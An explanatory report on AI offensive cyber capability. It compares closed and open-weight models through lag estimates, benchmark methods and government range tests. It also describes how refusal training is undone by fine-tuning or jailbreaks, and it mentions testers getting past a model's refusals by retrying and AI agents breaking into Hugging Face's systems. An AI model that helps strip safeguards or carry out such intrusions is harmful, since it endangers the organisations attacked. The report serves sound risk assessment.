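# Closed or open-weight: which AI model should set the offensive baseline?

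## The two candidate baselines and the terms used to compare them

AI models can help people attack computer systems or defend them. Comparing these two effects requires a figure for what an attacker with AI can do. That figure usually comes from the test scores of a single model, called the offensive baseline. The two candidates are the strongest closed model, which only its developer can run and restrict, and the strongest open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter.

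In the autumn of 2026 the choice of baseline made a large difference. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published a test of closed OpenAI models on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model attempts a whole attack, from first access to final goal. Unlike earlier AISI ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path planted for models to find. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on cyber security, reviewed its design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still broke into it in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168.

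An October test of a downloadable model had a more modest result. Irregular, an AI security firm, ran GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three of them at least once. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), that was the strongest performance Irregular had recorded from an openly available model.

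The two tests differ, so their results can't be compared directly, and the Zero Energy result needs some discounting. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists AISI's own caveats, including that no human or AI team responded to the intrusion and that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared American models on a single range with Kimi K3, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot was about to publish. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps.

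A defender who plans against Astra has to expect an attacker who can get through a well-secured network without human help for a few hundred dollars, while one who plans against GLM-5.3 expects an attacker whose model only occasionally finishes a long attack.

### Why the comparison needs a figure for offence

Comparing offence and defence means judging whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, for a given kind of target and over a given period. For example, a company that installs security updates within two weeks may be fast enough if attackers need a month to turn a newly published flaw into a working attack, but far too slow if a model does it for them overnight. The company knows its own tools and speed but cannot see the attackers' tools, so it, or whoever advises it, uses a model's test score as a proxy for them.

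The same model can appear on both sides of the comparison. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The article also describes a voluntary White House framework for reviewing the cyber risk of certain closed frontier models. The framework reportedly leaves out open models so far, so the choice of which models count as the threat already affects what officials examine.

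### Closed and open-weight models

Training a language model sets the values of a very large set of numbers, called its parameters or weights. Anyone who has the file of these numbers and enough computing power can run the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* distinguishes closed from open-weight models by who can access the parameters. The developer of a closed model keeps them private, and other people can use the model only through an interface that the developer controls. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model. According to AISI, this lets users keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to a particular task and rely on a version that no provider can change or withdraw. It also lets researchers do safety work that requires access to the weights.

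The word "closed" covers three situations, and the identity of the strongest closed model depends on which of them one counts:

- **Public.** Ordinary customers can use the model through the developer's service. GPT-6.2 Astra has been in this state since its launch in November 2026.
- **Restricted.** Only selected users have access. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, first released Claude Mythos Preview this way. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, explain that the company expected the model's skill at building exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) to spread, and wanted to give trusted defenders a head start.
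- **Internal.** Only the developer, and perhaps a few outside testers, can run the model. Before Astra's release, OpenAI wrote that preliminary tests could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability. One way for a model to reach that level is to devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when it has only a high-level goal to work from.

Outsiders may learn of an internal model late or never. A baseline that rests on the best public closed model can therefore be out of date at publication.

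An open-weight model can also start out closed. In August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would withhold the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks and give only selected security partners access during that time (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). GLM-5.3 was a restricted closed model for that period and counts as open-weight from the day people could download it.

"The strongest open-weight model" also needs a qualifier, because which model is strongest depends on the test. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on the cyber index of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Moonshot later introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it calls its most capable open-weight model in the three-trillion-parameter class. But Moonshot had deliberately reduced that model's offensive cyber skills, according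 to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). An analyst who used the best general-purpose open-weight model as the cyber baseline could therefore set it too low.

### Safeguards, and what remains of them after a download

Developers guard against misuse with model-level and system-level safeguards. Model-level safeguards are part of the model's parameters. The main one is a trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. System-level safeguards are added around a hosted model and include classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), monitoring, identity checks and account bans.

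GPT-6 Astra has safeguards in both its parameters and the service that runs it. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test using cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. For accounts that look risky, OpenAI also monitors a longer stretch of the user's activity and applies a stricter limit on what the model will help with. That limit depends on the parameters and the service together. According to OpenAI's safety documentation for Astra, training enabled the model to refuse more broadly, and it does so for users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk.

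System-level safeguards depend on the developer's control over access, so they no longer apply when someone downloads a model and runs it on private hardware. The developer has no account to suspend and no traffic to monitor. The effects of refusal training remain in the downloaded weights, but AISI notes that people who hold the weights can often reverse this training easily. Researchers have documented this since Llama 2, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2023. The usual method is fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. AISI's testers met few refusals from recent open-weight models even without fine-tuning.

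A developer also cannot recall released weights. If OpenAI finds a hole in the protection around a hosted model, it can change the service for every user at once or switch the model off. A developer permanently loses those options once the weights are public, because people can copy the file, share it and run it where nobody monitors them. The model's usefulness to an attacker can also increase after release. If someone finds a better way to fine-tune or equip the model a year later, everyone who kept a copy can use the improvement.

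### What a dangerous-capability test measures

A dangerous-capability test measures skills that could help someone cause serious harm, such as building software exploits or troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. AISI uses two formats to test cyber security skills, one of which is narrow tasks that each check a specific skill. Its comparison of open and closed models used 70 of these tasks and gave each model five attempts per task. The tasks ranged from problems for people with a technical background but little security experience to problems for experts with at least ten years of experience.

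Cyber ranges test whether a model can follow a plan throughout a long attack. The Last Ones, the range on which AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. When a model stalls on a range, it is hard to tell whether it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has the skill but lost track of the long task.

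Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into tools, prompts, training and computing to bring out a model's full ability. AISI made no special elicitation effort for the open-weight models and thinks its figures slightly understate their ability. Zorz reports that AISI also expects better tools around the model, larger budgets or a human guiding it could improve the Zero Energy results.

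Testers often switch off a closed model's safeguards. In the July evaluation, AISI and CAISI disabled the American models' system-level safeguards, which stay on in the public versions, to measure the models' maximum capability. AISI also disabled the cyber safeguards for Zero Energy, and it warns in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the results do not reflect performance in public deployment. Kimi K3's safeguards, by contrast, did not stop it from attempting exploits and attacks during the July tests.

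Scores on the same chart can describe what very different groups of people could do. A closed model's score with safeguards off describes what its developer could do with it, or someone who had stolen its parameters or defeated every protection. An open-weight model's score describes roughly what anyone with the file, some skill and a similar computing budget could do.

### Lag and score gap

Researchers measure the distance between the two candidates as a lag or a score gap. The lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. The score gap is the difference between the best closed and the best open-weight score on the same date. A hypothetical test scored out of 100 shows how one can be large while the other is small.

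| Date | Best closed score | Best open-weight score |
|---|---|---|
| January | 40 | 15 |
| July | 60 | 40 |
| August | 90 | 40 |

An open-weight model reaches 40 points in July, six months after a closed model did, so the lag at that score is six months. The best closed model in July scores 60, so the score gap is 20 points. In August a new closed model scores 90. The score gap grows to 50 points, but the lag at 40 points is still six months. The lag at 90 points is not yet known because no open-weight model has reached that score.

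A lag can therefore be measured only for a score that open-weight models have already reached, and applying it to today's best closed model is a forecast. AISI cautioned that its own estimate of four to seven months was not a prediction of how soon open-weight models would repeat the jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026. The lag also depends on the starting date. If the developer in the example had been running its 40-point model internally since the previous October, the lag counted from then would be nine months.

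Some publications give both measures. Epoch AI, for instance, reported that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, on its index of general capability in early 2026. The lag sets defenders' preparation time, the period in which they can use or study a closed model's capability before an open-weight model matches it. Defenders without access to the closed model benefit less from that period.

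### The question and the two positions

Should a comparison of AI-enabled attack and defence at a given date use the strongest closed model or the strongest open-weight model to represent the attackers?

Supporters of the open-weight baseline judge attackers' capability by the models they can run privately, where no developer can monitor them or refuse their requests. Saxe takes this side in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, which looks at what criminal groups could do with AI agents on their own machines.

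Supporters of the closed baseline argue that the offensive baseline should reflect the strongest capability in existence, because some attackers may gain access to it and others will soon match it. The NCSC leans towards this view in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), where it writes that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

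## How far behind open-weight models are on general ability tests

The choice of baseline matters more the further open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Several groups have measured this lag on general ability tests, which cover subjects such as mathematics, science, coding and work with long documents. Their estimates for 2026 range from just over a month to ten months. Much of that spread comes from differences in method, so a defender who plans around one of these estimates needs to know the method behind it.

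General tests are only an indirect guide to attack skills. Epoch AI tracks those skills in a separate cyber index, and governments run their own tests of them. The advantage of general tests is their long record, which covers hundreds of models.

### How to compute a lag

As a formula, the lag L of an open-weight model that came out on date D is the time since T, the earliest date on which a closed model had reached its score:

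L = D − T

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this formula to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, scored 51. The first closed model at that level was GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released on 5 March, so the lag was 103 days, or 3.4 months. The best closed model in June, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, 9 points more than GLM-5.2. Across the 23 open-weight models that set a new open record on this index, yaroslavvb found lags from 2.2 months (DeepSeek V4 Pro) to 9.8 months (DeepSeek V3).

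The result also depends on the day of the measurement. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares releases since May 2024 on the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models from different years. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach its score. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, only because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2, the leading public closed model.

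The lag is lowest on the day an open-weight model is released and grows by a day every day until a better one appears. Suppose a model is 60 days behind at release and remains the best open-weight model for 90 days. The lag grows from 60 to 150 days and averages 105. Raschka's release-day figures include 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Ergo, an Amazon model that led the American open-weight models in December 2026. A defender estimating what attackers can run on a typical day should expect a longer lag than the release-day figure.

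### Epoch's index and its results

A single test is useful for only a few years, because models soon answer nearly all of it correctly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a way round this: a statistical framework that puts models and tests on one scale, so that researchers can compare two models even if nobody ran them on the same tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) works this way. Each model has a capability C, and each test has a difficulty b and a slope a. The score to expect from a model on a test is

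expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − b)))

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. A steep slope means scores rise quickly around that point. Epoch AI estimates capability, difficulty and slope together from the scores it has collected, and requires at least four tests for each model. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

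Epoch's 2024 report on open models estimated a much longer lag than its later work with the index. According to TIME, the report put the best open models about a year behind closed ones and found that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4.

In October 2025, Luke Emberson of Epoch AI used the index to make a new estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Plotted over time, the best closed scores and the best open-weight scores each form a rising line. Emberson averaged the horizontal distance between the lines (the lag) and the vertical distance (the score gap). For January 2023 to October 2025, the estimated average lag was 3.5 months (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3), and the average gap was 7 points.

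Epoch's May 2026 figures of four months and 8 points come from a different procedure. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Jack Edwards and Emberson took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. They then averaged the results. The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the lag is growing, because the procedure changed and four months is well inside the earlier interval.

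The definition of "not significantly better" makes a larger difference. Edwards and Emberson resampled the test scores many times and recalculated the index each time. They counted an open-weight model as caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations, so it could lose nine times out of ten and still count. Epoch AI found that the average lag rises from four months to six if the open-weight model's best estimate has to be higher than the closed model's.

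The 8-point gap in ECI scores supports the longer figure of six months. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points take almost seven months. Six months is therefore the better estimate of how long attackers will probably take to get a given level of general ability after closed models reach it, while four months is closer to the shortest time it might take.

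### Why one model can be 16 months, 71 days or no time behind

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024. Its lag depends on which closed model one compares it with:

| Closed model | Release date | Lag of Llama 3.1 405B | Source of the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | 14 March 2023 | 16 months | Epoch's 2024 report, in TIME |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 71 days | Raschka |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | None | Epoch AI, October 2025 |

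The 16 months is how long it took after GPT-4's release before anyone could download a model as good. On WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* likewise found that Llama took more than a year to match GPT-4. The 71 days is the time between the first closed model to reach Llama's score and Llama's own release on 23 July. GPT-4o was released 71 days before that date, and Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* gives both models an ECI score of 128.

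GPT-4 scores about 126 on the same index, so a two-point difference moved the starting date by 14 months. This was possible because closed models had hardly advanced in the meantime. GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, and Epoch AI notes that no later model has led for much more than three months. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, two points would shift the date by less than two months.

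In the third row, Epoch AI rated Llama level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on general ability because the difference between their scores was within the margin of error. But Epoch AI also reports that Llama scored 8% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, compared with 18% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An analyst who assumed from the general index that the two models had equal offensive skill would have overestimated Llama.

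### Public tests, private tests and leaked questions

Anyone can see the questions in a public test, including model developers, and the questions can end up in a model's training data by accident or on purpose (RedMonk, 2026). Developers can also build practice tasks that closely resemble the test, which *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes as an easy way to raise a score. Both raise a model's score more than its ability. If open-weight developers do more of this than closed ones, public tests make the lag look shorter than it is.

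Håvard Ihle and a co-author looked for this effect by comparing nine public tests with eight private ones, whose questions are wholly or mostly secret. They divided each test into score levels, usually five percentage points apart, and measured how long after a closed model first crossed each level an open-weight model did. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, so if o1-preview was the first closed model to cross a level and R1 the first open-weight model, the lag was 130 days. Ihle (2026) reported that open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones.

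Interconnects, an AI newsletter, describes the same pattern. It says the leading Chinese open-weight developers probably focus slightly more on benchmarks than American closed developers do. It lists WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, among the tests on which open-weight models are very far behind. But it also calls these models strong and rejects the idea that their reputation comes only from benchmark training.

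Leaked questions may not explain the whole difference. People who run private tests often send their questions to an outside hosting company rather than to a Chinese developer's own service, and a faulty installation at the hosting company can lower an open-weight model's score. The private and public tests also cover different subjects. All three tests that Ihle classed as reasoning were private, so some of the longer lag may reflect a weakness in reasoning. Both problems could make 8 to 10 months an overestimate.

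The private figure is still the more relevant figure for an offensive baseline. Like a private test, an attacker's target is usually something no developer has used as practice material.

### How the choice of tests affects the trend

Tests also become less informative with age, because once several models score close to the maximum, a test can no longer show which is better. Researchers call such a test saturated. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many school and university subjects, is an example. Llama 3.1 405B, a downloadable model from July 2024, scores 85% on it, and the highest score that Epoch AI lists for any model is 88%. The gap is much larger on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where Llama scores 51% and the best model 97%. On the ECI, Llama scores 128 and the best closed model of late 2026 scores 173. Looking only at MMLU would make Llama seem almost as good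 as the best closed models.

Cloutier and colleagues divided the history of language models into three periods and chose new tests for each to avoid saturated ones. They measured how long open-weight models took to catch up with each period's first leading closed model. OpenAI's o1-preview opened the second period, and an updated DeepSeek-R1 matched it after 8.5 months. The third period began with Claude Opus 4.5, which Kimi K2.6 passed after 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to catch up has halved with each period.

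That trend measures progress towards a fixed target, the level of Claude Opus 4.5, but closed models kept improving while open-weight developers worked to reach it. In the third period, OpenAI and Anthropic together released a model every 51 days on average, or about three in 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues also found that Kimi K3 scored above Claude Fable 5 on their own composite, yet they prefer Fable 5 for daily work.

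How far Kimi K3 trails closed models depends on the index used. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) measured its lag as the time since the release of the closed models scoring just above and just below it. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary estimate of its ECI score. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3 is especially good at coding. The ECI has no such fixed weights and gives more influence to tests that separate models well.

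The same difference helps explain why analysts disagree about the direction of the trend. On the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb found that the lag had peaked around December 2024 and then shrunk to between 2 and 3.5 months. In Ihle's study, the lag was smallest around January 2025 and had grown since. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* analyzed 18 Artificial Analysis measures separately. The lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two on the coding index but had grown moderately on most other measures. The average lag stayed just under five months.

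The Doubleword article's title comes from extending one index's trend line until the lag of open-weight models reached zero. On the date this predicted, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind by Raschka's count.

Coding is closely related to hacking, so the rapid progress in coding matters more to a cyber defender than the flat average does. For other threats, the average may be the better guide. The lag is also longer in some areas far from coding. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

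### Models missing from the counts

All these counts start when a closed model becomes public or, at the earliest, when its developer announces it, so they leave out any earlier internal use. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Counting from the end of training, Llama 3.1 405B took more than 23 months to match it, instead of 16. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April, according to scaling01, which cites Anthropic's documentation. If Claude Fable 5.1 had also been in internal use for six weeks beforehand, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been 106 days behind at its release instead of 64.

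The end point needs no such correction, because outside attackers can use an open-weight model only once its weights are public.

Some closed models are missing from the published counts. Epoch scores a model only if enough public test results exist, and it warns that closed developers sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Claude Mythos Preview had no official ECI score, so scaling01 estimated one by converting Anthropic's own version of the index. Raschka cautions that developers may have reached the scores in his count earlier with private models. These omissions make the published lags too short as a measure of the distance from the best model in existence, but they matter less for a comparison with the best model that defenders can use.

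Hardware creates a further delay for some attackers. The three best open-weight models in April 2026 each had at least a trillion parameters (Artificial Analysis, 2026), far too many for an ordinary computer to run. Models that fit on a consumer graphics card took up to a year to match the best closed models, according to an August 2025 analysis by Epoch AI. The lags described above therefore apply to groups that can rent or buy servers, and a person with one gaming computer is further behind.

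### A shorter lag can hide a larger gap

Open-weight models can trail closed models by fewer months than before and still be further behind in ability, because closed models now improve faster. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before.

The time horizon gives a simple way to estimate the effect. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines it as the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. Suppose the time horizon of the best closed model doubles every d months. An open-weight model with a lag of L months stands where the closed frontier stood L months ago, and the frontier has doubled L/d times since then. The closed model's time horizon is therefore longer by a factor of

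2^(L/d)

With a lag of 8 months and a doubling time of 7 months, the closed model's time horizon is 2.2 times the open-weight model's. METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, a lag of 6.5 months gives a factor of 3.5. The closed model's lead in task length has therefore grown by more than half, even though the lag has shrunk by a month and a half. To keep the factor at 2.2, open-weight developers would have had to cut the lag to about four months.

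The result of the calculation also varies widely with the lag estimate used. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, Epoch's average lag of four months gives a factor of 2.2. The 8 to 10 months that Ihle found on private tests give factors of 4.7 to 6.9.

The score gap offers a rough check. Epoch AI says that when it launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. If that relation still holds, the 8-point gap of May 2026 means time horizons differ by a factor of about three.

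These factors are illustrative and come from software tasks, which make up most of METR's tests. Nobody has shown that skill in biology or in attacks on real networks doubles at the same rate. A time horizon three times as long also doesn't make a model three times as dangerous. Both models may be able to carry out an attack that needs only an hour of skilled work, and both may fail at one that needs a month.

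Fast progress at the frontier also makes it harder to predict when open-weight models will match today's best closed model. In July 2026, scaling01 extended the ECI trends and estimated that Chinese models, including the leading open-weight ones, would match Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement. That is about twice the lag scaling01 measured for Kimi K3. The forecast date now looks too late. scaling01 put Mythos Preview at 161 and Claude Fable 5 at 160 on the ECI, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was ahead of Fable 5 on the Progress Index when Kimi's weights were released on 4 November. The two indexes differ, but this evidence suggests that an open-weight model roughly matched Mythos Preview's general ability seven months after its announcement.

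## GLM-5.2: cyber tests by the British and US governments

General indexes put the best open-weight models roughly six months behind closed ones, but they measure hacking only indirectly. By late July 2026, Britain's AISI and the US government's CAISI had directly compared the cyber skills of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, with those of earlier closed models. Although their tasks, budgets and statistics differed, both found that GLM-5.2 did about as well on self-contained hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model Anthropic released in February. On a long attack, AISI found that GLM-5.2 had a longer lag behind closed models.

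### Narrow tasks and a long attack at AISI

The 70 narrow tasks in AISI's study cover finding and exploiting software flaws, working out what a compiled program does (reverse engineering), attacking websites and breaking cryptography. There are 18 tasks at the lowest of the four levels, 25 at apprentice level, 19 at practitioner level and 8 at expert level. Each of the five attempts at a task could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes).

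GLM-5.2's success rate was close to those of Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the most capable cyber models of four months earlier. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) puts the gap to Opus 4.6 at 4.3 months. The success rates were close at all four difficulty levels, but the expert level has only eight tasks, each counting for 12.5 percentage points, so AISI could have missed a fairly large difference there. The result doesn't seem to depend on the token budget. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the study's other open-weight model, still matched the same closed models when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens per task.

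For the long attack, AISI ran each model ten times on the 32-step range The Last Ones, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run, and scored it by the average number of steps completed. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, so its score was about the same as that of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
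| GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | The Last Ones | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI's main result, a lag of four to seven months, comes from the two GLM-5.2 rows. DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged by more than seven months on the range, where it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed cyber model of its time. On the narrow tasks, Clark reads AISI's chart as placing DeepSeek V4 Pro between GPT-5, from August 2025, and Opus 4.5, which would make its lag five to eight months.

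AISI compared these figures with its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, which had trailed by 6 to 10 months. The lag has clearly shrunk on narrow tasks. The range result is less convincing evidence of a shrinking lag, because just under seven months is within the earlier 6 to 10 months. AISI also gives the range result less weight because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks.

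### Why the lag is longer for a long attack

A model that is slightly less reliable at each step is much less likely to finish a long attack. Suppose every step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the model gets no second try. Its chance of completing all 32 steps is

p^32

A model that succeeds at 98% of steps finishes 52% of its attacks, while one that succeeds at 95% finishes only 19%. A test of single steps would show the two models three points apart, and a tester could easily call them equal. Real ranges allow repeated tries, and some steps are much harder than others, so these numbers are only illustrative. But they show how an open-weight model can match a February model on narrow tasks yet match only a November model on a whole attack.

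Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) suggests that GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11 because it lost track of the attack, not because it lacked a particular skill. Irregular ran the model on its own servers through three sets of tests. GLM-5.2 did best on the short technical tasks, solving three that required several stages of exploitation and a change of approach after a first failure. It solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios or the open-ended research tasks on real software. In many of the attack scenarios, it finished the reconnaissance or broke in at an early stage, then failed to carry that progress through the remaining steps.

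Irregular judged GLM-5.2's techniques comparable in depth to those of Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three closed models did better on the multi-stage scenarios. Irregular attributed the difference more to sustained execution than to hacking knowledge.

Another open-weight model soon overcame this weakness. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on these scenarios, and closed models began solving them in early 2026. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* records the first solution by an open-weight model. Kimi K3 kept track of stolen credentials and several machines through repeated setbacks, which GLM-5.2 had not done. The strongest closed models were still clearly more reliable.

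The lag that matters to a defender depends on how much the attacker does by hand. A skilled criminal can check the model's work after each step, correct it and restart the model when it goes off track. That turns one long attack into a series of short tasks, for which GLM-5.2 was about four months behind. An attacker who wants to launch hundreds of attacks without supervising them needs a model that can complete a long attack on its own, and there the lag was closer to seven months.

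### CAISI's scores and its 400-point scale

CAISI finished its own assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released it on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). It ran the downloaded weights on its own servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had installed the model correctly. Faulty installation is a known problem in tests of open-weight models, but this check makes it an unlikely explanation for low scores.

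CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports new results on two cyber tests. ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed, contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for up to 16 achievements per flaw, from triggering a crash to running code of the attacker's choice. CTF-Archive draws on 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which a solver breaks into a program or system to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

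| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |

To combine such results, CAISI fits a statistical model much like the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each AI model has a capability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability of success is

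p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

Unlike Epoch's formula, this one has no separate slope for each test. It implies that the odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). When two AI models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in capability. CAISI draws its charts so that a tenfold ratio equals 400 points, the same convention as in chess ratings:

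difference in points = 400 × log10(odds of A / odds of B)

For example, GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of the CTF-Archive challenges, which gives odds of 0.393 / 0.607, or 0.65. GPT-5.5 solved 70.5%, which gives odds of 0.705 / 0.295, or 2.39. GPT-5.5's odds are 3.7 times GLM-5.2's, and 400 times the base-10 logarithm of that ratio is about 227 points.

This figure comes from one benchmark, whereas CAISI's fitted scale also draws on ExploitBench and two older cyber tests. It probably understates the gap the fitted scale would show for the same answers, because averaging over easy and hard tasks shrinks the difference. For example, on a test where half the tasks are easy and half are hard, Model B might have odds of success of 10 on the easy tasks and 0.1 on the hard ones, for an average score of 50%. If Model A has ten times the odds on every task, it is 400 points better. Its odds are 100 and 1, and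 its average score is 74.5%. Converting the two averages to points gives a gap of only 186.

On the fitted scale, GLM-5.2 was about as capable at cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, a lag of four months, which agrees with AISI's result on narrow tasks. Overall, it was about as capable as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of six months. CAISI still called it significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

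Both of the newly reported cyber tests are public, so the problem with public tests described in the previous section may apply to them. GLM-5.2's software scores from the same assessment show how much it can matter whether a test is public. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of repairing real programs, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 42% and 78%. The two tests differ in more than secrecy, but CAISI's estimate of a four-month cyber lag would be better supported if it included a private cyber test.

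### What the test settings say about attackers

CAISI measured the capability scores with the closed models' system-level safeguards switched off. GLM-5.2 had no such safeguards because CAISI ran it on its own servers. All the models kept their trained refusals, and CAISI did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed.

The closed models' scores therefore exceed what an ordinary customer could easily obtain for an attack. GLM-5.2's score is the minimum an attacker could obtain, because an attacker can run the model as CAISI did and also remove its refusals.

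The refusals probably lowered GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score only slightly. In a separate safeguard test, CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks of up to 300 messages each, and it never refused. CAISI also wrote 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, covering activities such as sabotage and evading defences, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. It still refused most when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed.

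This protection does little against someone who describes the work neutrally, because building an exploit looks much the same whether the person plans to use it or to show a software company that a flaw is serious. AISI also got past refusals from DeepSeek V4 Pro, which sometimes declined reverse-engineering tasks but complied after the testers tried again a few times.

In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models in the comparison, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI scored only whether the model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct. SaferAI, a non-profit, has also tested GLM-5.2.

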